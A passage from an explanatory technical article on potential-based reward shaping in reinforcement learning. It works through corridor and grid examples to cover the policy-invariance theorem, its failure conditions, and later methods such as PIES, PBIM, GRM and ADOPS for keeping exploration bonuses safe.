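Q′(s, a) = E[ r + F(s, s′) + γ max Q′(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the modified process M′, in which the agent receives the base reward plus F. In a finite process with γ below 1, the equation has only one solution. The optimal Q-values of M′ are therefore

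**Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)**

The subtracted amount depends on the state but not on the action, so the best action in each state stays the best.

In the corridor from the first section, with γ = 0.9, suppose cells 1 to 9 have potentials 0.1 to 0.9 and every other cell, including the charger, has a potential of 0. In cell 5, the optimal Q-values without shaping are 0.656 for going right and 0.531 for going left. With shaping, both fall by 0.5, to 0.156 and 0.031, so going right is still better by 0.125.

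### Policies that are only nearly optimal

Shaping also preserves how close every policy is to optimal, which matters because agents in practice often learn policies that are good but not optimal. Without this property, a policy could be close to optimal in M′ and still be poor in M. The same steps, with the maximum in the Bellman equation replaced by the action the policy takes, show that shaping lowers the policy's value in each state by Φ(s). The optimal value also falls by Φ(s), so the gap between the two is unchanged. For example, a policy within 0.05 of the optimum in M′ is also within 0.05 of the optimum in M.

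Shaping therefore preserves the whole ranking of policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Φ(s) as a credit attached to the state, which any policy starting there loses. Conversely, if an added reward shifts the return of every trajectory by an amount that depends only on the starting state, it is potential-based.

Shaping preserves the difference between two actions' values, but not their ratio. In cell 5 of the corridor, shaping lowers the value of going left from 81% to 20% of the value of going right. Anyone measuring how close an agent comes to the best possible score should therefore use the base reward alone.

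### Why no other form is safe in every task

The other half of the theorem concerns shaping rewards F that no potential function can produce. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on selecting input features for classifiers, restates it with explicit conditions. For any given states, actions, discount factor and such an F, there exist transition probabilities and a base reward for which no optimal policy of M′ is optimal in M.

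In the theorem, F is fixed first and a task where it does harm is chosen afterwards, so the theorem doesn't imply that F does harm in the task the designer has in mind. In their abstract, Ng, Harada and Russell write that any other transformation "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made".

The original bonus in the chain is not potential-based, and whether it changes the optimal policy depends on the size of the goal reward. A potential-based F must give the same discounted total for any two routes with the same start, end and number of steps. With γ = 0.99, an agent that goes from the second state to the first and back collects bonuses of 0 + 0.99 × 3 = 2.97, while one that goes to the third state and back collects 3 + 0 = 3. The totals differ, so no potential function produces this bonus. At this discount factor, the bonus was still harmless when the goal reward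 was 100. With a goal reward of 40, it changes the optimal policy, because going straight to the goal returns about 45 with the bonus and shuttling back and forth forever returns about 51. Without the bonus, going to the goal would still be far better, returning about 36 compared with −100 for shuttling.

The general argument is similar. If F isn't potential-based, some pair of infinite trajectories from the same state must differ in their total shaping reward. Suppose A collects one more point of shaping reward than B. In an environment where the agent can follow either, we can choose a base reward that makes B better by half a point. B is then the right choice in M, but A is better by half a point once shaping is added.

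The 1999 proof allows a move from any state to any other, so in a grid world its counterexample to other forms of shaping could involve teleportation. Jenner and colleagues showed that ruling out impossible moves gives the designer little extra freedom. Suppose the designer knows which moves are impossible and nothing else about the transitions. Bounded potential-based shaping is still the only additive form that is always safe, provided that wherever two next states are possible, the agent could have a separate action for reaching each. A grid world with walls in unknown places meets this condition.

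Knowing more about the task helps, as with the one-time bonus for a key, which relies on knowing that every successful run must pick it up. Some other bonuses are in fact potential-based. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −2 in every state produces a flat bonus of 0.2 per step, since 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2. This is why the flat bonus does no harm in a task that never ends. It does harm in the corridor because the charger is a terminal state, so its potential must be zero, while the flat bonus would require it to be −2.

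Some shaping rewards that depend on more than the current move are also safe, although the theorem doesn't cover them. Bahrpeyma describes two methods that Forbes and colleagues developed for exploration bonuses. *Generalized reward matching* gives the agent a bonus and subtracts it by the end of the episode, scaled up to offset discounting. At γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 subtracted eight steps later becomes a deduction of 1/0.9⁸, or about 2.3. The discounted total of bonuses and deductions is then zero on every trajectory, so no policy gains an advantage. The other method, ADOPS, uses the agent's value estimates to correct the bonus whenever it would make a worse action look as good as the best one. On Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS kept the benefit of the exploration bonus, while earlier corrections in the style of potential-based shaping did no better than no bonus. Its guarantee depends on the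 learner settling on stable policies.

### Other changes to the reward that preserve optimal policies

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how many safe changes there are when the designer knows the environment completely, for finite processes that run without end. They were interested in the reverse problem, inferring a reward from someone's behaviour, where it matters which rewards lead to the same behaviour and so can't be told apart.

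The simplest safe change is to multiply the whole reward by a positive constant. Another, called *S′-redistribution*, shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average reward the same. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, so "right" works eight times in ten and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The designer could add 1 point when the move works and subtract 4 when it fails. The average change is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so no Q-value changes.

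This shaping reward isn't potential-based, and a small change to the task can make it fail. If the floor is slightly drier, so that "right" works nine times in ten, the same numbers average to a bonus of 0.5 for every attempt to go right. With γ = 0.9, a robot next to the charger then gets more than 2 points by turning back and shuttling forever, compared with 1 for docking. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that redistribution that has no effect in one environment can produce practically any reward in another, wherever the transition probabilities differ. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because the proof that it preserves optimal policies doesn't depend on those probabilities. This matters, for example, when an agent trains in a simulator and then works on a real floor.

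The full set of safe changes is much larger. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old one exactly when there is some function Ψ of the state such that

E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that were optimal under the old reward and for no others. Ψ serves as the optimal value function for the new reward. The optimal actions must achieve it exactly, and the rest may fall short by any amount. In the corridor, for example, the designer could replace the reward altogether with 0 for going right and −1 for going left, for all cells to the left of the charger. With Ψ = 0 everywhere, the condition holds. The optimal policy is still to go right, although docking now earns nothing.

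To use this freedom, however, the designer must know which actions are optimal, which means having already solved the task. The freedom also shrinks if nearly optimal policies matter. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) cites a result by Skalse and Abate that two rewards rank all policies alike in a given environment if and only if they differ by potential-based shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling.

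| What the change must preserve | Changes that do so |
|---|---|
| Optimal policies, whatever the transitions and base reward | Potential-based shaping, positive scaling |
| The ranking of all policies in one known environment | The same, plus S′-redistribution |
| Optimal policies in one known environment | Any reward that satisfies the condition with Ψ |

Potential-based shaping appears in all three rows because the condition with Ψ also covers it. It is the natural choice for a designer who wants to add hints without first working out the environment.

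### Shaping as a set of starting values

Shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but it affects tabular Q-learning in the same way as adding Φ(s) to the initial Q-values, as Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Suppose two learners go through the same sequence of moves. One receives F and starts with some table of Q-values, such as all zeros. The other never receives F, but starts with the same table with Φ(s) added to each entry. Their tables differ by Φ(s) throughout learning.

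The proof is by induction. Suppose the entries of the second learner are still Q(s, a) + Φ(s), where Q(s, a) is the shaped learner's entry. After a move from s to s′ with base reward r, the shaped learner corrects its entry in proportion to the error

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The second learner's error has no F in it, but its entries contain the potentials:

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

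Taking Φ(s′) out of the maximum turns the second expression into the first. Both learners therefore change their entries by the same amount, which leaves the difference of Φ(s) between them unchanged. Because the entries differ by Φ(s) at the start, they still differ by Φ(s) after every update.

In the corridor example, with the same potentials as before, let γ = 0.9 and the step size be 0.5. When the robot moves from cell 5 to cell 6, the shaped learner receives F = 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.04 and raises its entry from 0 to 0.02. The other learner raises its entry from 0.5 to 0.52, halfway to its target of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the robot moves left to cell 4 instead, the entries for that move become −0.07 and 0.43. Both learners therefore value moving right 0.09 more than moving left.

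So far we have assumed that the two learners make the same moves. To show that they would choose the same moves, Wiewiora needs a condition on how they pick actions. The probability of each action must depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state, so that adding a constant to all of them has no effect. He calls such policies *advantage-based*. The greedy and ε-greedy rules qualify, and so does the softmax rule, which gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. A rule that made the probabilities proportional to the Q-values themselves would not qualify. With Q-values of 0.2 and 0.1, it would choose the first action two-thirds of the time, but if both rose by 1, it would choose that action only slightly more than half the time.

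The equivalence also shows why the theorem holds. Under the usual conditions, Q-learning converges to the optimal Q-values from any starting table. The second learner therefore ends up with Q(s, a) for any Φ, and the shaped learner ends up with Q(s, a) − Φ(s), as the Bellman proof requires. The equivalence also explains how shaping helps. The potential function provides a first guess at the value of each state, which guides the agent's early choices and is gradually replaced by experience. A bonus that isn't potential-based can keep distorting the comparison between actions for as long as the agent trains.

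A potential function can slow learning even though it leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because the first guess it provides for the Q-values can mislead the agent. Wiewiora points to earlier results on tasks where the agent has to reach a goal. If the Q-values start below their true optimal values, finding the goal even once may take a time that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the Q-values start above their optimal values and actions have deterministic outcomes, the time grows only polynomially. With high starting values, the actions the agent tries turn out worse than estimated, so it moves on to actions it hasn't tried yet.

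For a small task with a table of values, Wiewiora advises leaving out the shaping rewards and initializing the table with the potentials. Sutton and Barto also recommend setting initial values instead of putting hints in the reward. For learners that use a table, initializing with the potentials is equivalent to shaping with them. Wiewiora's proof extends to Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the next action the agent actually takes, and to other methods of the same family. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the equivalence also holds for neural networks. An update to a network changes its estimates for many states at once, and a designer can't just write a chosen value into each state beforehand. Wiewiora expected that shaping might still be useful in tasks with continuous states, where there is no table to fill in.

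## Conditions under which the guarantee fails

Policy invariance depends on the shaping rewards cancelling to leave only the potential of the starting state. Ordinary training code can easily break this cancellation by ending an episode in a state with non-zero potential, computing the shaping reward with a different discount factor from the learner's, letting the potential depend on the action, or changing the potential during training. All of these problems have known remedies, though some give up part of the benefit of shaping.

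### The state in which a run ends

For a run that stops after N steps, the telescoping sum gives a shaped return of

G′ = G + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Grześ (2017) points out in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the agent's actions determine where and when an episode ends, so they affect the final state's discounted potential, γᴺΦ(s_N). If that term isn't zero, the agent may choose an ending for its potential instead of its reward.

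Grześ's example has a state with potential 0 from which the agent can step into either of two terminal states. One gives a base reward of 0 and has a potential of 1000. The other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent gets 1000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second. The worse ending wins when

1000γ > 100 + 10γ, or γ > 10/99

which is about 0.101. Practically every discount factor in use is higher than that.

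| | Worse ending | Better ending |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward | 0 | 100 |
| Potential | 1000 | 10 |
| Shaped reward at γ = 0.99 | 990 | 109.9 |
| Shaped reward with both potentials set to 0 | 0 | 100 |

The remedy is the usual rule of giving the state in which a run stops a potential of zero. The last step then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up on the way. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping *reward* for the last step to zero instead, and the 2017 paper explains why that fails. Suppose the state just before the worse ending has the potential of 1000, and the state just before the better ending has the potential of 10. The agent collects 1000γ on its way to the worse ending, and keeps it if the last step has no shaping reward. With a terminal potential of zero, the last step has a shaping reward of −1000, which after discounting cancels the 1000γ.

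The guarantee can fail when a program ends the run as soon as the agent reaches a goal with nonzero potential C. This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem, whose version for endless runs treats a goal as a state the agent never leaves. In that version, the agent receives γC − C at every step it stays at the goal, and the discounted sum of these amounts is −C, which cancels the C it gained on arrival. If the run stops on arrival, the agent never receives those amounts, so the C is not cancelled.

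Giving every terminal state the same non-zero potential C works only without discounting, where the leftover term is the same constant for every ending. This is why the goal potential of 9 in Klassen's chain did no harm. With discounting, the leftover term is γᴺC, which also depends on the number of steps N in the run. A positive C therefore rewards early arrival, while a negative C rewards delay and can make reaching the goal worse than never reaching it. If the last step has a base reward of 1 and the goal has a potential of −5, arriving contributes γᴺ⁻¹(1 − 5γ) to the total, which is negative for any γ above 0.2.

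The leftover term also matters in learning algorithms that plan with a model. R-max, for example, learns how the environment works and, to encourage exploration, assumes that any action it hasn't tried often enough leads to an imaginary state of the highest possible value. Its plans stop at such unknown states, so these act as terminal states even when the real task never ends. If their potentials are all zero, shaping has no effect on where R-max explores, however informative the potential is elsewhere, so here the designer wants the leftover term. Grześ proves that R-max keeps the optimism its guarantees need if unknown states have potentials of zero or more and known terminal states have a potential of zero, whatever the potentials elsewhere. An earlier analysis by Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov required a potential at least as high as the optimal value in every state, and Grześ traces that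 stricter requirement to a term they had added by mistake.

### Time limits

A time limit can turn any state into a terminal one. Take the corridor again, without discounting and with a limit of 20 moves. Suppose cells 1 to 9 have potentials of 0.2 to 1.8, while the charger and the starting cell have 0. A robot that docks has a shaped return of 1. A robot that walks to cell 9 and then moves back and forth between cells 8 and 9 has a shaped return of 1.6, because time runs out when it is in cell 8, which has a potential of 1.6 instead of the 0 required for terminal states.

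Grześ's rule therefore sets a state's potential to 0 only when the run ends there. Cell 8 keeps its potential of 1.6 when the robot passes through it, but has a potential of 0 when the run stops there. The shuttling robot's last move, from cell 9 to cell 8, then has a shaping reward of −1.8, which brings the robot's total down to 0.

Some time limits exist only for convenience. For example, an experimenter may periodically return a robot to the start, while the Q-learning update still adds the estimated value of the last state, as if the robot had continued. The last state should then keep its ordinary potential, because setting it to zero would omit γΦ(s′) from the shaping reward for the last move. The potential should be zero exactly where the update assigns a value of zero to future rewards.

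The guarantee also doesn't hold for planners that look a fixed number of steps ahead. A non-zero potential at the horizon can stand in for the rewards beyond it, which the planner would otherwise ignore. Grześ cites a proof by Eck and colleagues that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policy only in the limit, as the horizon grows.

### Two different discount factors

The γ in the shaping reward must be the one in the learner's update, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, state explicitly. It is an easy condition to break, for example by tuning the learner's discount factor and forgetting that the shaping code has its own copy. Write γ_F for the factor in the shaping reward and γ for the learner's. Then

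γ_FΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ_F − γ)Φ(s′)

The expression in square brackets is correct potential-based shaping. The rest is an ordinary bonus for arriving in s′, which the agent can collect any number of times.

The most common case is probably leaving γ out of the shaping term F, so that γ_F = 1. Suppose the corridor robot learns with γ = 0.9, has the same potentials of 0.2 to 1.8, and stands in cell 9, next to the charger.

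| From cell 9 | Correct shaping | Shaping without γ |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Shuttle between cells 8 and 9 forever | −1.8 | −0.1 |

With correct shaping, docking is better by 1, the same as without shaping. Leaving out γ makes staying near the charger forever better than docking. With the original potentials of 0.1 to 0.9, the same mistake would do no damage at this point, because docking would still be worth 0.1 and shuttling would be worth about −0.05. A designer could repeat the error in several projects and notice it only when using a larger potential.

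If γ_F is smaller than γ, the extra term penalises every arrival in a state with positive potential. This can favour short episodes or routes through unpromising states.

Grześ reaches the same conclusion using a linear program for solving Markov decision processes. The program's unknowns are the discounted numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward changes the quantity the program maximises only by a constant, because the unknowns cancel. They don't cancel when the added term is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so the designer would have to fit the shaping reward to the environment's transition probabilities to keep the optimal policy unchanged.

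### Potentials that depend on the action

A designer often knows which action is good, not which state. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended potentials to pairs of state and action, which they call advice. In the look-ahead version the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. (A look-back version uses the previous action instead, so the agent need not have chosen its next action when it computes the reward.)

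The shaping rewards still cancel along a run, but they now leave −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action the agent chooses. In cell 5 of the corridor, the optimal Q-values with γ = 0.9 are 0.656 for going right and 0.531 for going left. Suppose the designer recommends going right by giving it a potential of 0.5 in that cell and going left a potential of 0. The shaped Q-values are then 0.156 for right and 0.531 for left. An agent that picks the action with the higher value goes left, against both the advice and the optimal policy.

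To correct this, the agent must add the potential back when choosing an action, picking the one with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a). This restores the original values of 0.656 and 0.531. The correction also makes the advice useful early in training. When all the learned values are still zero, the sum is 0.5 for going right and 0 for going left, so the agent follows the advice until the learned values outweigh it. A potential that depends only on the state needs no such correction.

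### Potentials that change during learning

The proofs so far assume that the designer fixes the potential before training starts. Many methods compute it along the way instead, for example from the agent's own value estimates. Laud had argued that an agent can't settle until its potential function does. Devlin and Kudenko proved that it can, provided the shaping reward uses each state's potential at the time of the visit:

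F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time when the agent arrived in s, and t′ the time when it arrived in s′. The potential added when the agent enters a state is then the same as the potential subtracted when it leaves, even if the potential function has changed in between. The sum still reduces to −Φ(s₀, t₀), provided the last state meets the usual condition.

When the potential changes during learning, a natural implementation that looks up both potentials in the current table after each move breaks the guarantee. Suppose the potential is a novelty score that falls from 3 to 2 as soon as the agent visits a state. Without discounting, the agent gains 3 on entering and loses only 2 on leaving, for a net gain of 1 on every such visit as long as the scores can keep falling. To avoid this, the program has to store the potential it used on arrival and subtract that value when the agent leaves.

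Devlin and Kudenko tested the theorem with potentials that contained no useful knowledge and never converged. Their agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each step gave a reward of −1 and the goal gave 100, and an episode restarted if it reached 1,000 steps. In one condition, every state the agent entered received a fresh random potential between 0 and 50. In the other, the potential was random between 0 and the state's distance to the goal, which on average pulled the agent away from the goal. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, agents in both conditions learned the 41-step route, as did agents without shaping.

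The shaped agents took longer to learn. Fully random potentials slowed learning more than the other kind, since the right path through a maze sometimes leads away from the goal. The experiment shows how much noise a simple learner can tolerate when it uses a table of Q-values, no discounting, and exploration that falls to zero over the first 500 episodes. It gives no reason to expect a benefit from changing potentials, though Devlin and Kudenko refer to earlier implementations that did speed up learning. In their two-agent game, random potentials changed how often the agents reached each equilibrium but created no new equilibria.

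If the potential function changes during learning, shaping is no longer equivalent to initializing the Q-values with the potentials. A designer can write the initial potentials into the Q-table, but not later changes that are still unknown. After the potential of s′ changes, a move into s′ changes the shaped agent's Q-value for that action by a different amount than it changes the initialized agent's. The two agents may then explore differently, although in single-agent settings both still converge to an optimal policy under the usual conditions.

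The timing rule is harder to follow for the many modern learners that keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions from which they learn repeatedly. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of recomputing old shaping rewards. Suppose that, without discounting, a stored move went from a potential of 2 to one of 3, so F was 1, and that the two potentials have since risen to 6 and 7. Recomputing both gives 7 − 6 = 1, which is valid shaping under the current potential. Recomputing only the arrival potential gives 7 − 2 = 5, which doesn't come from any single potential function. Even when both are recomputed, the reward changes slightly after every update of the potential, and the theorem doesn't cover whether a neural network learns well under these changes.

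If the potential depends on parts of the learner itself, such as its network weights or the contents of its buffer, Bahrpeyma argues that the guarantee applies to a larger process whose state includes those parts, and doesn't automatically carry over to the original task. The review also describes a weaker result from Lidayan and colleagues (2025) for potentials that depend on the whole history of interaction. If such a potential is bounded and only rises during training, the shaped policy eventually comes within any chosen margin of optimal, because a potential with almost no room left to rise can't add much reward for the wrong behaviour.

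### Turning an arbitrary reward into a potential

The main inconvenience of potential-based shaping is that people tend to think in rewards. An expert might want to encourage the same action in two neighbouring states and give it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other, the undiscounted shaping reward is 1 − 1 = 0, so the action gets no encouragement. Potentials that change over time seemed to offer a way around this. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tried to let the expert specify any bonus R† and have the program find the matching potential.

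Their method learns a second table of values, Φ(s, a), alongside the Q-values. It trains this table on the *negative* of the expert's bonus. Once the table has settled, it satisfies, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

and rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a). The left side is the shaping reward for look-ahead advice. If the bonus is 1 on every step and γ = 0.9, for instance, Φ settles at −10, and the shaping reward is 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, as the expert intended.

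In a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, the expert rewarded every move right or down. Agents that received this bonus directly got worse with training because they found a loop that gave more reward than reaching the goal. Agents with the converted bonus learned faster than agents without advice. On cart-pole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright, the bonus rewarded pushing in the direction the pole leaned. With the best discount factor for each method, agents with the converted bonus balanced the pole for an average of 9,982 out of a possible 10,000 steps over the last tenth of training, compared with 9,511 for the direct bonus and 5,115 for no advice. With a discount factor of 0.8 for all three, the averages were 8,662, 6,357 and 5,115, respectively.

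Harutyunyan and colleagues also claimed that the agent needn't add the potential back when choosing actions. In their derivation, the shaped Q-values differ from the original ones by Φ₀(s, a), the initial potential, which they set to zero. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) that this holds only for the agent's first action. For an action at time t, the remaining shaping rewards add up to −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the potential at that time and is no longer zero.

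Once Φ has settled, the shaping reward equals the expert's bonus on average. An agent that adds nothing back is therefore learning from the base reward plus an arbitrary bonus, which is the arrangement potential-based shaping was supposed to replace. The equality holds only after Φ has settled, which may be why the converted bonus avoided the loop during the 100 episodes of the grid experiment.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the flaw on a 2 × 2 grid with bad advice. The goal gave a reward of 1, and the expert gave 1 for every move away from it. Agents using the 2015 method never settled on the shortest route, and more exploration didn't help. Even with the discount factor of only 0.3 used in the test, looping can earn more than reaching the goal. If the start is diagonally opposite the goal, an agent one step from the goal can earn 1 by entering it, or 1/(1 − 0.3²), about 1.1, by stepping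 away and back forever.

Adding Φₜ back at every choice restored the method's guarantee but made the method unhelpful. Agents with the correction found the shortest route despite the bad advice, but with good advice they learned more slowly than agents with no advice. This happens because the Q-values lag behind the potentials. Suppose all values start at zero, the step size is 0.2, and the agent takes an action the expert rewards with 1. The action's potential drops to −0.2, but its Q-value stays at 0 because the shaping reward for that move was calculated from the old potentials. The agent chooses its next action using the sum of the Q-value and the potential, which is now −0.2 for the recommended action and 0 for the untried ones, so following good advice makes the agent less likely to follow it again.

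### Policy-invariant explicit shaping

Behboudian and colleagues' replacement, *policy-invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its Q-values from the base reward only and learns Φ separately, from the negative of the expert's bonus as before. When it acts greedily, it picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Φ is negative for recommended behaviour, so subtracting it favours that behaviour. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on, the agent is an ordinary learner that has already gained some helpful experience.

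On the 2 × 2 grid, PIES agents found the shortest route despite bad advice, and with good advice they learned slightly faster than unadvised agents. The gain was clearer on the 20 × 20 grid and on cart-pole. But Behboudian and colleagues chose C to suit each test, and on the small grid the best value was 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is has to guess C. The guarantee also depends entirely on the period after the advice has gone, so training must continue long enough for the agent to recover from what it learned from the advice.

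### Making exploration bonuses safe

Later work has concentrated on exploration bonuses, which are hard to write as potentials because they depend on the agent's whole training history. *Random network distillation* (RND), a well-known example, rewards the agent for reaching states where a neural network predicts badly, usually because it was trained on few similar states. Such bonuses can change the optimal policy. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for unpredictable observations stayed to watch a screen of flashing random images.

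Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, start from a more general condition for safe shaping in episodes of N steps. At every step t, the average of

γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ

must not depend on the action the agent takes at that step. Grześ's rule achieves this by making the first term zero, together with a potential that doesn't depend on the action. But the two terms may both depend on the action if the dependence cancels.

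PBIM uses that freedom. Let Uₜ be the discounted total of the bonuses still to come in the episode. Then Uₜ equals the next bonus plus γUₜ₊₁, so any bonus is already a difference of potentials, with Φₜ = −Uₜ. The program doesn't need to know Uₜ, because the agent receives the bonus as usual. The only correction comes at the end of the episode, when PBIM deducts all the bonuses the agent has collected, scaled up to undo the discounting. At any moment, the bonuses still to come will all be cancelled, and the agent can no longer change the deduction for past ones. This requires that a bonus never depend on later actions. RND meets the requirement, but *empowerment*, a reward for being in states where the agent's future actions have a lot of influence, does not.

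If shaping gives the agent bonuses throughout an episode and deducts them at the end, the agent may at first learn that terminal states, usually including the goal, are bad. A normalized version subtracts the average bonus from each step, so the final deduction averages zero.

PBIM is the special case of generalized reward matching (GRM) that makes every deduction at the end of the episode. The designer can choose a shorter delay, but a delay of 0 steps cancels each bonus immediately and leaves no shaping. Forbes and colleagues report that both methods kept agents from settling on worse policies in a key-and-door grid world and a cliff-walking task, and sometimes sped up training.

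The scaling factor becomes a serious problem in long episodes. Episodes in the earlier successful tests lasted at most 640 steps, for which the factor is about 620 at γ = 0.99. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried the same methods on Montezuma's Revenge, where an episode can last 4,500 steps and the factor reaches about 10¹⁹. After deductions of that size, the PBIM agents stood still with a probability of practically 1 and never scored. GRM worked best with a one-step delay, which leaves the agent little time to benefit from a bonus before losing it.

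ADOPS, the 2025 paper's method, uses separate value estimates for base rewards and bonuses to decide when a bonus needs correcting. Suppose that in some state its current policy is worth 5 in base reward and 2 in bonuses, for a total of 7. Another action is worth only 4 in base reward but 4 in bonuses, for a total of 8. ADOPS cuts the bonus by slightly more than 1, which brings the inferior action's total just below 7. If the action's bonuses had been worth only 2.5, its total would have been 6.5, and ADOPS would not have changed them. In the opposite case, where an action is at least as good as the current policy in base reward but a lack of bonuses makes it look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus.

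ADOPS allows shaping rewards that no potential function can produce. For example, doubling the base reward preserves the optimal policies. GRM can't represent this change, but an ideal ADOPS with exact values would leave it untouched. ADOPS gets around the 1999 result that only potential-based shaping is safe in every task by using what the learner has found out about the current task. Its guarantee is therefore only as good as the learner's estimates, and it also assumes that the learner never settles on a policy when changing one action would be clearly better.

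On Montezuma's Revenge, all the agents learned with PPO and an RND bonus, and the comparison was with the uncorrected bonus.

| Method | When it preserves the optimal policies | Score against the uncorrected bonus |
|---|---|---|
| PIES | After the advice or bonus has faded to zero | Lower, not quite significantly (p = 0.059) |
| PBIM | In episodes, if bonuses don't depend on later actions | No score at all, in one run per version |
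| GRM | The same as PBIM | Lower (p = 0.009 normalized, 0.031 not) |
| ADOPS | If the value estimates are accurate and the learner settles on a stable policy | Higher on average |

PIES did well at first, then lost ground as its bonus approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered. The agent apparently needs the bonus throughout training in this game, so a method whose guarantee holds only once the bonus is gone is of little use. ADOPS significantly outperformed PIES, GRM and PBIM, but only one of its three versions significantly outperformed the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.038). That version phases in the correction gradually because the value estimates are poor early in training. Its guarantee therefore takes full effect only at the end of training, no earlier than with PIES, but the agent still has its bonus then.

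## Knowledge needed to design a potential function

The ideal potential function is the optimal value function, V*, which assigns each state the return that an optimal policy earns from there. Shaping lowers every Q-value by Φ(s), so with Φ = V* an optimal action has a shaped Q-value of 0 and every other action has a negative one. Klassen notes that this would make learning easy. The average reward for a single move shows whether the move was good, so the agent doesn't have to look further ahead.

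In the corridor with γ = 0.9, V* is 0.590 in cell 4, 0.656 in cell 5 and 0.729 in cell 6. From cell 5, a step to the right earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.656 = 0, and a step to the left earns 0.9 × 0.590 − 0.656 = −0.125. If the Q-table starts at zero, the entries for going right are already correct, and the entry for going left becomes negative after one try. The robot therefore takes at most one wrong step in each cell, apart from its random ε-greedy moves.

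V* is what the agent is trying to learn, so, as *Reward Shaping with Subgoals for Social Navigation* (2021) points out, it becomes available only after learning, too late for shaping to speed it up. *Potential-based Reward Shaping in Sokoban* (2021) shows the problem in a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets. A search program supplied the distance to a solution, and using this distance in the potential sped up learning. But the search takes too long on harder puzzles, so this potential is available only for puzzles that a program can already solve. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes an ideal potential for writing computer-checked proofs, which rises while a proof is free of errors and collapses at the first error. Because the true values of unfinished proofs aren't available, the paper uses this potential only as a model of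 a good reward signal.

Designers therefore use an estimate of V* as the potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, cite a remark in the 1999 paper that shaping can help even when the potential is very different from V*. The knowledge a designer needs depends on what determines V* in the task.

### Distance and the reliability of actions

Klassen's slides describe the simplest experiment in the 1999 paper, in which an agent crosses an n × n grid from one corner to the opposite one. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random one. Every move gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, so V* is minus the expected number of moves to the goal. To estimate V*, the designer needs to know the distance to the goal and the average progress per move.

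In most cells the random moves cancel out, since two of the four directions lead closer to the goal and two lead away from it. An attempt to approach the goal therefore covers 0.8 cells on average, which gives the estimate

Φ₀(s) = −(Manhattan distance to the goal) / 0.8

The Manhattan distance is the number of cells across plus the number of cells up or down. On a 10 × 10 grid, the start is 18 cells from the goal, so its potential is −22.5, and each cell of progress raises the potential by 1.25. The estimate is slightly inaccurate along the edges that lead to the goal, where only one of the four possible random moves brings the agent closer.

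Ng, Harada and Russell tried Φ₀ and half of it. The average reward for one move in a typical cell, including the 1-point penalty, is as follows.

| Potential | Trying to approach the goal | Trying to move away | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5Φ₀ | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Φ₀ | 0 | −2 | 2 |

With Φ₀ at full strength, a good move earns 0 on average, as it would with V*. In the learning curves that Klassen reproduces, agents learned fastest with Φ₀. They also learned faster with half of Φ₀ than with no shaping, although half of Φ₀ underestimates the remaining distance by a factor of two everywhere. In their abstract, Ng, Harada and Russell report "substantial reductions in learning time" from potentials based on distances and subgoals.

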